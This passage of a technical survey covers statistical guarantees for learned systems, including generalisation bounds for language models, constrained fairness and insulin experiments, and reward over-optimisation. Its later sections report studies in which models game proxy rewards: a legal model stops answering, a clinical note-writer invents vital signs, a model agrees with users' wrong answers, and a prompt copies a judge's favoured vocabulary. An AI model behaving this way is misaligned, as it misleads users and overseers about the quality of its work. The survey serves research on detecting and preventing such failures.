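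Finally, "no solution found" is useful only if there is a fallback. Usually there is, such as keeping the current insulin settings, and the reinforcement learning version of the algorithm requires only that a new policy be no more harmful than the current one. But a hospital facing a new disease has no established treatment, and doing nothing may be the most harmful option. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not be viable in such cases, and suggest the weaker rule of returning a solution unless the data show with high confidence that it is unacceptable. With 1,000 test cases and a 5% limit on harm, this rule, using Hoeffding's inequality, would accept any candidate with an observed harm rate of up to 8.9%.

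## Error bounds computed for large neural networks

A safety test on held-out data works for a network of any size, but it doesn't explain why a network with more weights than training examples should do well on new cases. A bound computed from the training data might explain it, but the classical bounds on the error rates of large networks are above 100%, and a 2016 experiment showed that tighter constants would not bring them below 100%.

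### Networks that can memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A network with 1.65 million weights matched every training label both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. A larger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

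With random labels, the estimation gap is about 90 percentage points. Any bound that depends only on the feasible set, the training method and the number of examples must therefore be at least that large for the true labels too, where the gap is only 14 points. That rules out bounds based on the VC dimension or on the strictest kind of stability, which ignores the labels. Penalties on large weights don't explain the difference either, since turning off both the penalty and the random cropping of images lowered this network's test accuracy by only about three points.

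Researchers then tried counting only the solutions that training actually reaches, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as data accumulate. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. With 16 times as much data, the test error fell to about a third, but the weights moved further from their starting values, and the bounds grew more than sixfold. (Larger batches gave better results.)

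They also constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails. In the simplest, each input has a few informative coordinates and D coordinates of pure noise. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier whose output is the sum of an informative part and a noise part. The informative part adds 4 in favour of the right label on every input. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 more, because the classifier has memorised that example's noise. On a new input, the noise part is random, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, this is about 1, so the noise rarely outweighs the informative part and the classifier is almost never wrong.

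Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a set that is exactly as likely a sample as the original. On the reversed set the noise part contributes −32, so the classifier trained on the original set gets every example wrong. Uniform convergence requires a single collection of samples, with total probability 1 − δ, on which every solution the algorithm might return has a small gap. If δ is at most a quarter, any collection with that probability contains some sample and its reversed version, and the classifier trained on the sample has a gap of nearly 1 on the reversed version. The bound therefore stays near 1 even if Θ is restricted to the classifiers that training returns, although nearly all of them are excellent.

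Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1. Their proof covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and doesn't cover training with an explicit penalty. It also doesn't rule out bounds on a simplified classifier. Deleting the noise part of the linear classifier leaves one that is accurate and has so few parameters that an ordinary bound works. Most of the bounds computed for language models apply to a simplified model of this kind.

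### Counting bits instead of solutions

The bound for K solutions in an earlier section divided the failure probability δ equally among them. The division can also be unequal, with larger shares for solutions that have short descriptions.

Suppose everyone agrees in advance on a code that turns each solution θ into a string of C(θ) bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. Flip a coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The chance that they begin with θ's string is 2^(−C(θ)). They can't begin with two different strings from the code, so these chances add up to at most 1. We can therefore give each θ a failure probability of δ · 2^(−C(θ)) without exceeding δ in total. For scores between 0 and 1, setting Hoeffding's one-sided limit, exp(−2mt²), equal to θ's share and solving for t gives

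t(θ) = √( (C(θ) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no solution's estimated score exceeds its true score by more than that solution's t(θ). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound, multiplying t(θ) by the width of the scores' range when they don't lie between 0 and 1.

For a model that compresses to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and scores well on 100 million independent examples, setting δ = 0.05 gives t = √(5,545,180 / 200,000,000), or about 0.17. This holds even if the model learned from those examples. The failure probability δ has little effect, since ln(1/δ) is only about 3. At 32 bits per weight, however, the description of a large network is far too long for a useful bound.

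The usual way to shorten the description is quantisation, which restricts each weight to a few allowed values. In the simplest scheme described by *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), each weight is a whole number times a common scale, and ordinary lossless compression then shortens the list of whole numbers.

Unlike the classical bounds, this one distinguishes between Zhang and colleagues' two networks. Random labels in ten categories contain log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits each, and a network that has memorised them can't on average have a description shorter than the labels. At 3.3 bits per example, the formula gives a t of at least 1.07, whatever the sample size, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing for the memorising network. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) report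 a related effect in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They trained small language models on number sequences and quantised the models more and more coarsely. The models' recall of random sequences deteriorated much sooner than their recall of sequences generated by a short formula.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a probability distribution over solutions. Someone fixes a distribution P before seeing the data, and the algorithm returns another distribution, Q. The bound limits the average loss of solutions drawn from Q. It replaces C(θ) ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over draws from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one solution and P gives that solution 2^(−C), the divergence is C ln 2, as before. Spreading Q out reduces the divergence. A weight that could lie anywhere in a tenth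 of its possible range without harming the predictions adds about 3.3 bits instead of 32.

One can also measure a model's description length from its training losses. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds up the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the finished model's total loss on the same examples. On average, the difference is an upper bound on the description length. If the loss averages 3.5 bits per word before the model trains on each example and 3.0 for the finished model, the description takes at most half a bit per training word, however many weights the model has.

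### The first bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first error bounds for language models that were lower than the error of random guessing. They used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They counted each document as one example and capped the loss by mixing a uniform guess into every prediction.

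To get a short description, the researchers changed the training. The weights started at random values that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and training could move them only in a limited set of directions, also generated from a seed. The description then has to include only the distance moved in each direction. The resulting bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The model's measured loss was 10.53, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. A GPT-2 small trained without these restrictions had a measured loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76.

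In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens instead of documents. They applied the bound to Llama 2 models that others had compressed to about 2 bits per weight, with a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-weight model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-weight model, compared with 14.97 for guessing. For the smaller model, the square root in the formula is about 0.06 and the capped loss has a range of around 20 bits, so the margin is a little over 1 bit and the measured loss was roughly 3. For the larger model, the square root is 0.2 and the margin is about 4 bits, which is why its bound is worse even though it predicts text better.

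A bound computed by counting tokens, however, covers only the contexts in the data set, with the next token drawn afresh. If the data contain the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the bound covers other tokens that could have followed "The capital of France is", but not a new sentence about Peru. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well by memorising the one that happened to occur.

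Random guessing is also a very low standard. The same kind of bound for a simple table of how often each token occurs was 11.3 bits, better than the 12.12 from 2023 (though that figure counted documents). A table that also uses the previous token had a bound of 10.5, and longer contexts made the tables too big to do any better. The bound for a quantised GPT-2 small was 7.6, so it does certify that the model captures something beyond word frequencies and common pairs.

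### Do the bounds improve as models grow?

The 70-billion-weight result suggests that error bounds get worse as models grow, but all the Llama bounds used the same amount of data, whereas developers usually increase data along with model size. With 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and 2 bits per weight, the square root in the formula is about 0.19 for a model of any size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a finer bound that depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. Both this variation and the damage done by quantisation fall as models grow, so the bound improves even though the ratio of weights to tokens stays roughly constant.

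*Requential Coding* (2026) replaces quantisation with a code based on training data that models generate themselves. On 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the bound falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, which is still small by current standards. Bounds from ordinary quantisation get worse over the same range. With 20 tokens per weight, the largest model's certified gap is 0.26 nats, or about 0.4 bits. Loss per token depends on how the text is divided into tokens, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2, but the gap is far narrower than the margins of 2024.

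### Bounds for the original model

A bound for a compressed model doesn't automatically apply to the original. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) connect the two in *Bound to Disagree* by noting that if the original is wrong on some input, either the compressed model is wrong too or the two models disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the compressed model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels.

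For a network that reads handwritten digits, the compressed model's error bound was 2.45%. Adding one percentage point for disagreement between the compressed and original models gave a bound of 3.45% for the original, whose measured error was 0.50%. On CIFAR10, a standard network had a measured error of 5.84% and a bound of 35.06%, while a bound based on the size of the weights was 3.8 × 10²¹%. Random guessing has an error of 90% on both tasks.

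Their tightest bounds, 1.79% and 17.36%, used a simpler model that was trained on a random part of the data and got its own guarantee from testing on the rest. Labelling the roughly 9,000 images they used to measure disagreement would have given even tighter bounds. If the original network got 5.84% of those images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 7.4% at the same 99% confidence level. The method is most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

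Bazinet and colleagues also computed error bounds for two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using roughly 500,000 labelled reviews and several times as many without labels. They used a loss that can range from 0 to 0.18. DistilBERT had a bound of 0.059 and a measured loss of 0.012, while GPT-2 had a bound of 0.152 and a measured loss of 0.010. If the loss depends on the probability given to the wrong label, as its maximum suggests, then always giving both labels a probability of 50% would score 0.08, which is better than the GPT-2 bound. However, both models' bounds on the plain error rate were below the 50% expected from guessing.

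Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, keep the original weights too. They count the internal features that a model uses, as identified by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. For GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, their bounds are better than guessing once there are about 50,000 samples. But both networks are fixed before the test data arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and they acknowledge that it would give a tighter bound. They defend their own bound as a way to link generalisation to sparse features. That link seems weak, since the bound counts ways of choosing features after training is over and does little to explain why training worked.

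### Prompts and reinforcement learning

A description can be much shorter if the large model is fixed in advance and only a small change to it depends on the data. The smallest such change is a prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for an instruction that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech, with a language model supplying the probability P of each possible instruction. The best instruction was "Is this hate speech?", with an error of 13.1% on 160 examples and 11.2% on test data. The reported bound on the error, at 90% confidence, is 46.8%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The formula printed in the paper gives about 61% for the same inputs, so the reported bound may be too low.

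Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much stronger results. In such training, a model writes answers and a program checks them, for example by running unit tests. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, and first trained a "teacher" by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The penalty in the bound depends only on the length of the student's description, because the proof doesn't depend on how the student was found. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15 points lower on average.

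A model's answers are random, which the basic formula doesn't allow for. Zhu and colleagues treat each answer as a fixed function of the question and a list of random numbers drawn in advance. They sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 questions, which adds a little to the margin. Their formula gives the following at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training problems | Student's description | Margin below measured accuracy |
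|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. For database queries, a separate calculation based on the three-level reward used in training gives a certified accuracy of 56%. The student scored 64% and the base model 4%. The base model is a better comparison than random guessing, which would almost never produce a correct query. However, the checker rejected answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. That would also help explain how less than a kilobyte of changes could improve accuracy so much.

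The proof requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. The general-knowledge set includes well-known public tests, such as ARC and MMLU, that are years older than Qwen3.5. If the base model had already trained on those questions, its weights would contain information about the sample that the description length leaves out, and the guarantee would no longer follow. The same concern applies to prompts, but not to the Llama bounds, where the description length counts every weight.

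### What a small bound leaves open

Each of these numbers bounds an average over the distribution the data came from. A system that gave a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and the smallest margin in the table is 600 times as large. Accuracy also counts all failures equally, so a query that returns the wrong rows counts the same as one that deletes rows.

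Even a perfect bound for text prediction would not close the specification gap, because a model that predicts web text well also predicts its falsehoods and insults well. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of the Llama 2 models had worse bounds than the originals. The bounds measured only how well a model predicts ordinary text, and the further training that made the chat versions better at conversation had made them worse at this prediction.

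One could apply the same formula to a behavioural constraint by scoring each case for harm instead of accuracy. With the database student's 7,987 bits and 2.5 million training cases, the margin would be about 3.3 percentage points, so a 5% limit on the harm rate would require an observed rate below 1.7%. The same number of held-out cases would give a margin of 0.08 percentage points.

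## Experiments in which the true objective can be checked

A bound limits how far a solution's true objective can lie from its estimate, but the actual difference may be much smaller. To measure it, an experimenter needs a problem whose answer they know but withhold from the learner. A simulator provides one, because it can generate as many new cases as needed. A very large data set can also stand in for the whole population if the experimenter trains the learner on only a small part of it and tests the solution on the rest. Researchers who study chatbots usually treat the judgements of a strong model, called the reference reward, as the truth. They use a limited number of these judgements for training and then score the result with the same model.

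The experimenter can then compare the score the learner maximised with the value it achieved on the true objective. They can also repeat the procedure on fresh samples and count how often a guarantee fails.

### Predicting grades

Thomas and colleagues designed algorithms that test a candidate solution on held-out data before returning it. They first tried them on the artificial résumé problem, running 200 trials at each sample size with a limit of 0.1 on the difference between the groups' mean errors. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the limit, but it needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line in more than half of the trials. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and kept its failure rate below the permitted 5%. The earlier minimum of 1,900 is enough only when the measured difference is almost exactly zero, which is rare.

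They then used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They set the limit on the difference between the mean errors for women and men at 0.05, with δ = 0.05. For each student, they trained on all the others and compared the prediction with the student's real grades.

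Least squares underpredicted women's grades by 0.28 points relative to men's. The gap was 0.27 for both a small neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Adding a penalty helped only if its weight λ was right. The gap was still 0.26 with λ = 0.1, but 0.04 with λ = 1. Three variants of the constrained algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 in women's favour, and their mean squared error was slightly higher.

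The constrained algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. But any two runs shared all but one of their training students, so the runs are closer to one trial than to 43,303 independent ones, and they can't show how often the algorithm fails.

Another experiment on the same students did measure the failure rate. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. For each of several sample sizes, the researchers drew 250 training sets and used the students left out of each set to measure how the classifier really behaved. They did this for five definitions of fairness.

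| Definition | What it compares between women and men | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | The smaller share is at least 80% of the larger |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |

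For every definition and sample size, the constrained algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. With 250 trials, a measured rate near 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary classifiers typically broke the limits regardless of sample size. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, do not limit the probability of returning an unfair classifier, and they often broke the limits on small samples, even for the definitions they were built to enforce.

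A refusal to return a classifier counts as a success here. In some settings the constrained algorithms refused often or returned less accurate classifiers, but with enough data they consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best from the other algorithms. The fairness limits were also loose. A limit of 0.2 on the difference in false negative rates would let a classifier miss 40% of the women who go on to do well but only 20% of the men.

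### Setting insulin doses

For the insulin trials, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The simulated patient has type 1 diabetes and eats three meals a day, at random times and of random sizes. Before each meal, a calculator sets the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

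A policy is a choice of the two constants, CF and CR, and each day of treatment adds one record to the data. The algorithm gets a short list of alternatives and the records from the current treatment. It may switch only if a test shows, at the required confidence level, that low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death, won't become more common. Because the list is short, the algorithm can test every alternative on all the records instead of splitting them. It divides δ among the tests, as in the proof for finite feasible sets.

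The standard algorithm estimated the value of each policy from the same records and chose the highest. Its objective penalised low blood sugar, yet it often chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which puts its failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. It could make safe improvements with one to five months of data. The main results are for one simulated adult, but the paper reports that the approach also worked for all ten adults in the simulator.

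The same simulator produced the training records and the test, so the simulated patient's metabolism was the same in both, whereas a real patient's might change over five months.

### A language model and a learned measure of harm

Nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so developers usually train another model to recognise harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the safety test to such a model. Their data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with labels for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. A reward model learns to score helpfulness from these labels, and a cost model C learns to score harm. The cost model is trained so that the probability of people calling answer A more harmful than answer B is close to

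1 / (1 + e^(C(B) − C(A))).

The algorithm then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost below a limit τ. During training it uses a stricter limit than τ, which makes the chatbot more likely to pass the later test on held-out prompts.

The researchers trained three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, but measured the failure rate only for the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, no returned model exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. This is consistent with the guarantee, but zero failures in 30 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% that the guarantee allows. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a bad one.

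The baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of constraint but no safety test. In single runs at five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, and the new method met all five. GPT-4 also compared the answers that the larger Llama model gave to 100 prompts after training with each method. It preferred the new method's answers for helpfulness by 55 to 30 and for harmlessness by 46 to 29, and the rest were ties. Chance alone would produce a harmlessness lead that large about 6% of the time.

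The guarantee limits the average output of the cost model, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model fails to detect. The meaning of the limit is also unclear, because the formula above depends only on the difference between two costs, and adding 5 to every cost would fit the labels equally well. Safe RLHF has extra terms that push costs above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers.

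### Goodhart's law

A learner that optimises an imperfect score hard enough may exploit the score's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, the usual sign is that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could check the model's answers against an answer key. The proxy reward rose steadily throughout training. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

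The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. Before training, 90% of its responses contained one in the required format, and afterwards 10.9% did. The limit on response length explains at least part of this drop. The proxy rewarded responses longer than the limit, so they grew until the limit cut off the answer at the end. On the roughly 35 questions that the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But on a smaller test set it answered only five questions and got one right, so it isn't clear whether its legal reasoning changed. Sahoo and Shenk point out that testing the trained model with a longer limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room.

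Over-optimisation can occur without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose prompt was revised automatically. After the revision, a judge model passed 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%. The new prompt copied vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

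The optimizer's curse alone can't make a solution worse than the starting point. If the errors in the estimates are all of the same kind and are unrelated to the options' true values, the option with the highest estimate is on average at least as good as one picked at random. The result can be worse than that only if the score overrates bad options in particular. As Wahi notes, a score that is too high by the same amount for every option does no harm, because it still ranks the options correctly.

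### How far a given amount of data can take you

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy rewards on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √K and then levelled off or fell. K is the KL divergence from the previous section, and here it measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started.

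One way to move a model is best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. K is then at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data behind the proxy, but they found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simple mathematical model. Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. The data are M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the future prompts. Then no method of turning the data into a policy can raise the average true reward by more than

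σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The minimum is there because two separate limits apply, one from K and one from the data.

K limits the gain because good answers are rare. The original model's answers don't depend on the rewards, so the probability that it produces an answer x standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−x²/2). Making such answers typical requires a K of about x²/2, so a given K allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K).

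The limit from the data follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM will be relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of those answers is no better than average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among the 2pM relevant ones, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The same calculation gives the size of the optimizer's curse, with errors as the draws instead of real rewards.

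Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get fairly close to the limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and ranks them all. Choosing the highest-ranked answer from a random subset then gains about σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are both large. They describe this gain as within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, but that is true only when M is enormous or p is close to 1. With 300,000 comparisons, p = 1% and a large K, the upper limit is 4.2σ and the achievable gain is about 2.0σ. The formula for the gain also holds when the comparisons contain random mistakes, because the loss they cause shrinks towards zero as more answers are compared.

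Under this law, extra data increases the gain very little. If we ignore p, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the gain by only √2. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by about 40%.

### Testing the law

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the reference. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-weight model, and used the reference to compare the answers in pairs. This produced up to 300,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average reference reward over all values of n.

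For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explains 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The experiment therefore clearly rules out growth as fast as √M or M. It is much harder to distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which explains 99.0%, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range of M. For the larger proxies with noiseless comparisons, √(ln M) fits better by a small but statistically significant margin. For the smallest proxy with noisy comparisons, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, ln M fits slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%).

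In practice, K should grow like ln(pM). Moving the model less than this wastes some of the data, and moving it further risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising K by about 2.3. For best-of-n, where K is close to ln n − 1, this means increasing the number of answers in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The advice doesn't include a starting value for K, because that depends on p, a feature of the mathematical model that nobody has measured for real prompts. A developer would have to find a good K by experiment at one data size and scale it from there. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the K at which it occurs, and the researchers located each peak by looking at the reference reward. A developer who can't see the true reward may stop too early or too late and get a lower reward than the law predicts.

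The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak. In the proof, the proxy for each answer is the correct average of its true reward given the data, so optimising beyond the limit neither raises nor lowers the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the proxy differs from that average.

### A case small enough to calculate

Wahi gives an example with only five possible answers, in which the whole rise and fall can be worked out exactly.

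| Answer | Probability under the original model | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy's scores are nearly right for the three common answers and far too high for the two rare ones. A developer who checked it on a few dozen ordinary answers would probably be satisfied.

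Best-of-n returns answer c or something the proxy ranks lower only if all n draws are a, b or c, which has a probability of 0.96^n. Similar expressions hold for the other answers, and combining them gives an average true reward of

0.1 + 0.3 · 0.995^n + 0.5 · 0.96^n − 0.4 · 0.8^n − 0.5 · 0.5^n.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
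| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

At first, more draws mainly replace the useless answer a with b and c. The true reward peaks at n = 8, when the method returns c 55% of the time. After that, the method increasingly returns d and then e, and from n = 87 the result is worse than not optimising. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it does not show when to stop increasing n.

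Stopping early helps here because the proxy's worst mistakes are on rare answers. Wahi also considers a proxy that scores the common, useless answer 0.90, just above the 0.85 it gives to c. With this proxy, drawing two answers instead of one lowers the true reward from 0.309 to 0.179, so the best n is 1.

These examples also show how much a limit on K can guarantee. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error on any answer lies within a range of width w, optimisation can change the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most w√(K/2). For the first proxy at n = 8, this bound is 0.78 and the actual change is 0.10. For the second at n = 2, the bound is 0.30 and the actual change is 0.23. The bound is very loose in the first case and fairly tight in the second, and a developer who doesn't know where the proxy's errors are can't tell which case applies.

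### Labelling the answers that matter

If the dangerous mistakes are about rare answers, one remedy is to find those answers before training and correct the proxy. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which answers to show an expert who has time for only a few.

A random sample of the original model's answers will usually miss a rare mistake, so their method first optimises the model against the uncorrected proxy, which makes the overrated answers common. It then samples answers from this optimised model, giving extra weight to its less likely ones, and asks the expert to label the sample. They prove that sampling this way minimises an upper bound on the harm from the proxy's remaining errors, assuming that the proxy is never too far from the truth.

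One experiment used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy was another language model that scored the notes for completeness. It rewarded notes that included vital signs, even when the note-writing model had invented them. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the proxy's scoring instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the note-writing model on the revised proxy's scores.

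| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling the selected notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

About 1.6% of ordinary notes contain three invented vital signs, so a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including at least one, and it isn't surprising that the ordinary sample failed to reveal the problem. The remedy prevented the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than the untrained model's, so optimising this proxy brought little benefit apart from more complete notes.

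A second experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user states a wrong answer and the proxy rewards agreement. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising the uncorrected proxy raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but labelling the selected answers instead reduced it to 2.1%. Each correction applied only to the labelled answer, and the test used the same questions, so the experiment measures how quickly the method finds mistakes, not whether correcting some of them helps with new questions.

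The method requires an extra round of optimisation against a proxy that the developer already suspects is wrong. This extra round is cheap compared with paying experts for their time, and it is safe as long as nobody deploys the resulting model.

### Preparing for the worst reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes another remedy, which needs no new labels. It assumes that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. Many rewards have that correlation, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

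They obtain a formula for the worst case. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and let P be the new policy's average gain on the proxy. The gain in true reward is then at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation and action. Suppose P is 2 and χ² is 5. With r = 0.9 the true gain is at least 1.36. With r = 0.4 the formula gives −0.12, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. If the new policy does things that the trusted policy never does, the data place no limit at all on how bad they could be.

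Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a chatbot task with a reference reward model with 8 billion weights. Its worst-case reward was higher than that of an earlier method that penalises departures from the trusted policy, as expected, since the algorithm maximises worst-case reward. On the true reward, which neither method had access to during training, the new algorithm was only competitive with the earlier one. Averaging several proxies, a common defence, gave only a limited improvement on the chatbot task.

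The method's weak point is that nobody can measure the correlation r without the true reward. The researchers therefore tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

### When the truth is another model

The résumé problem has a formula for its true objective, and the legal questions have an answer key. Most of the chatbot experiments treat the output of another language model as the truth. Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation and recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures.

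Aouad and colleagues designed their experiment without a specification gap. The reference reward supplied all the labels, so the proxy differed from it only because the data were limited and the proxy was a smaller model. If people supply the labels, more data brings the proxy closer to what those people choose when they compare answers, which may include a bias towards long or confident answers. The scaling law doesn't cover this kind of error, which no number of comparisons would remove, and the experiment can't show how large it is. The researchers suggest testing the law with human preferences as one of the next steps.

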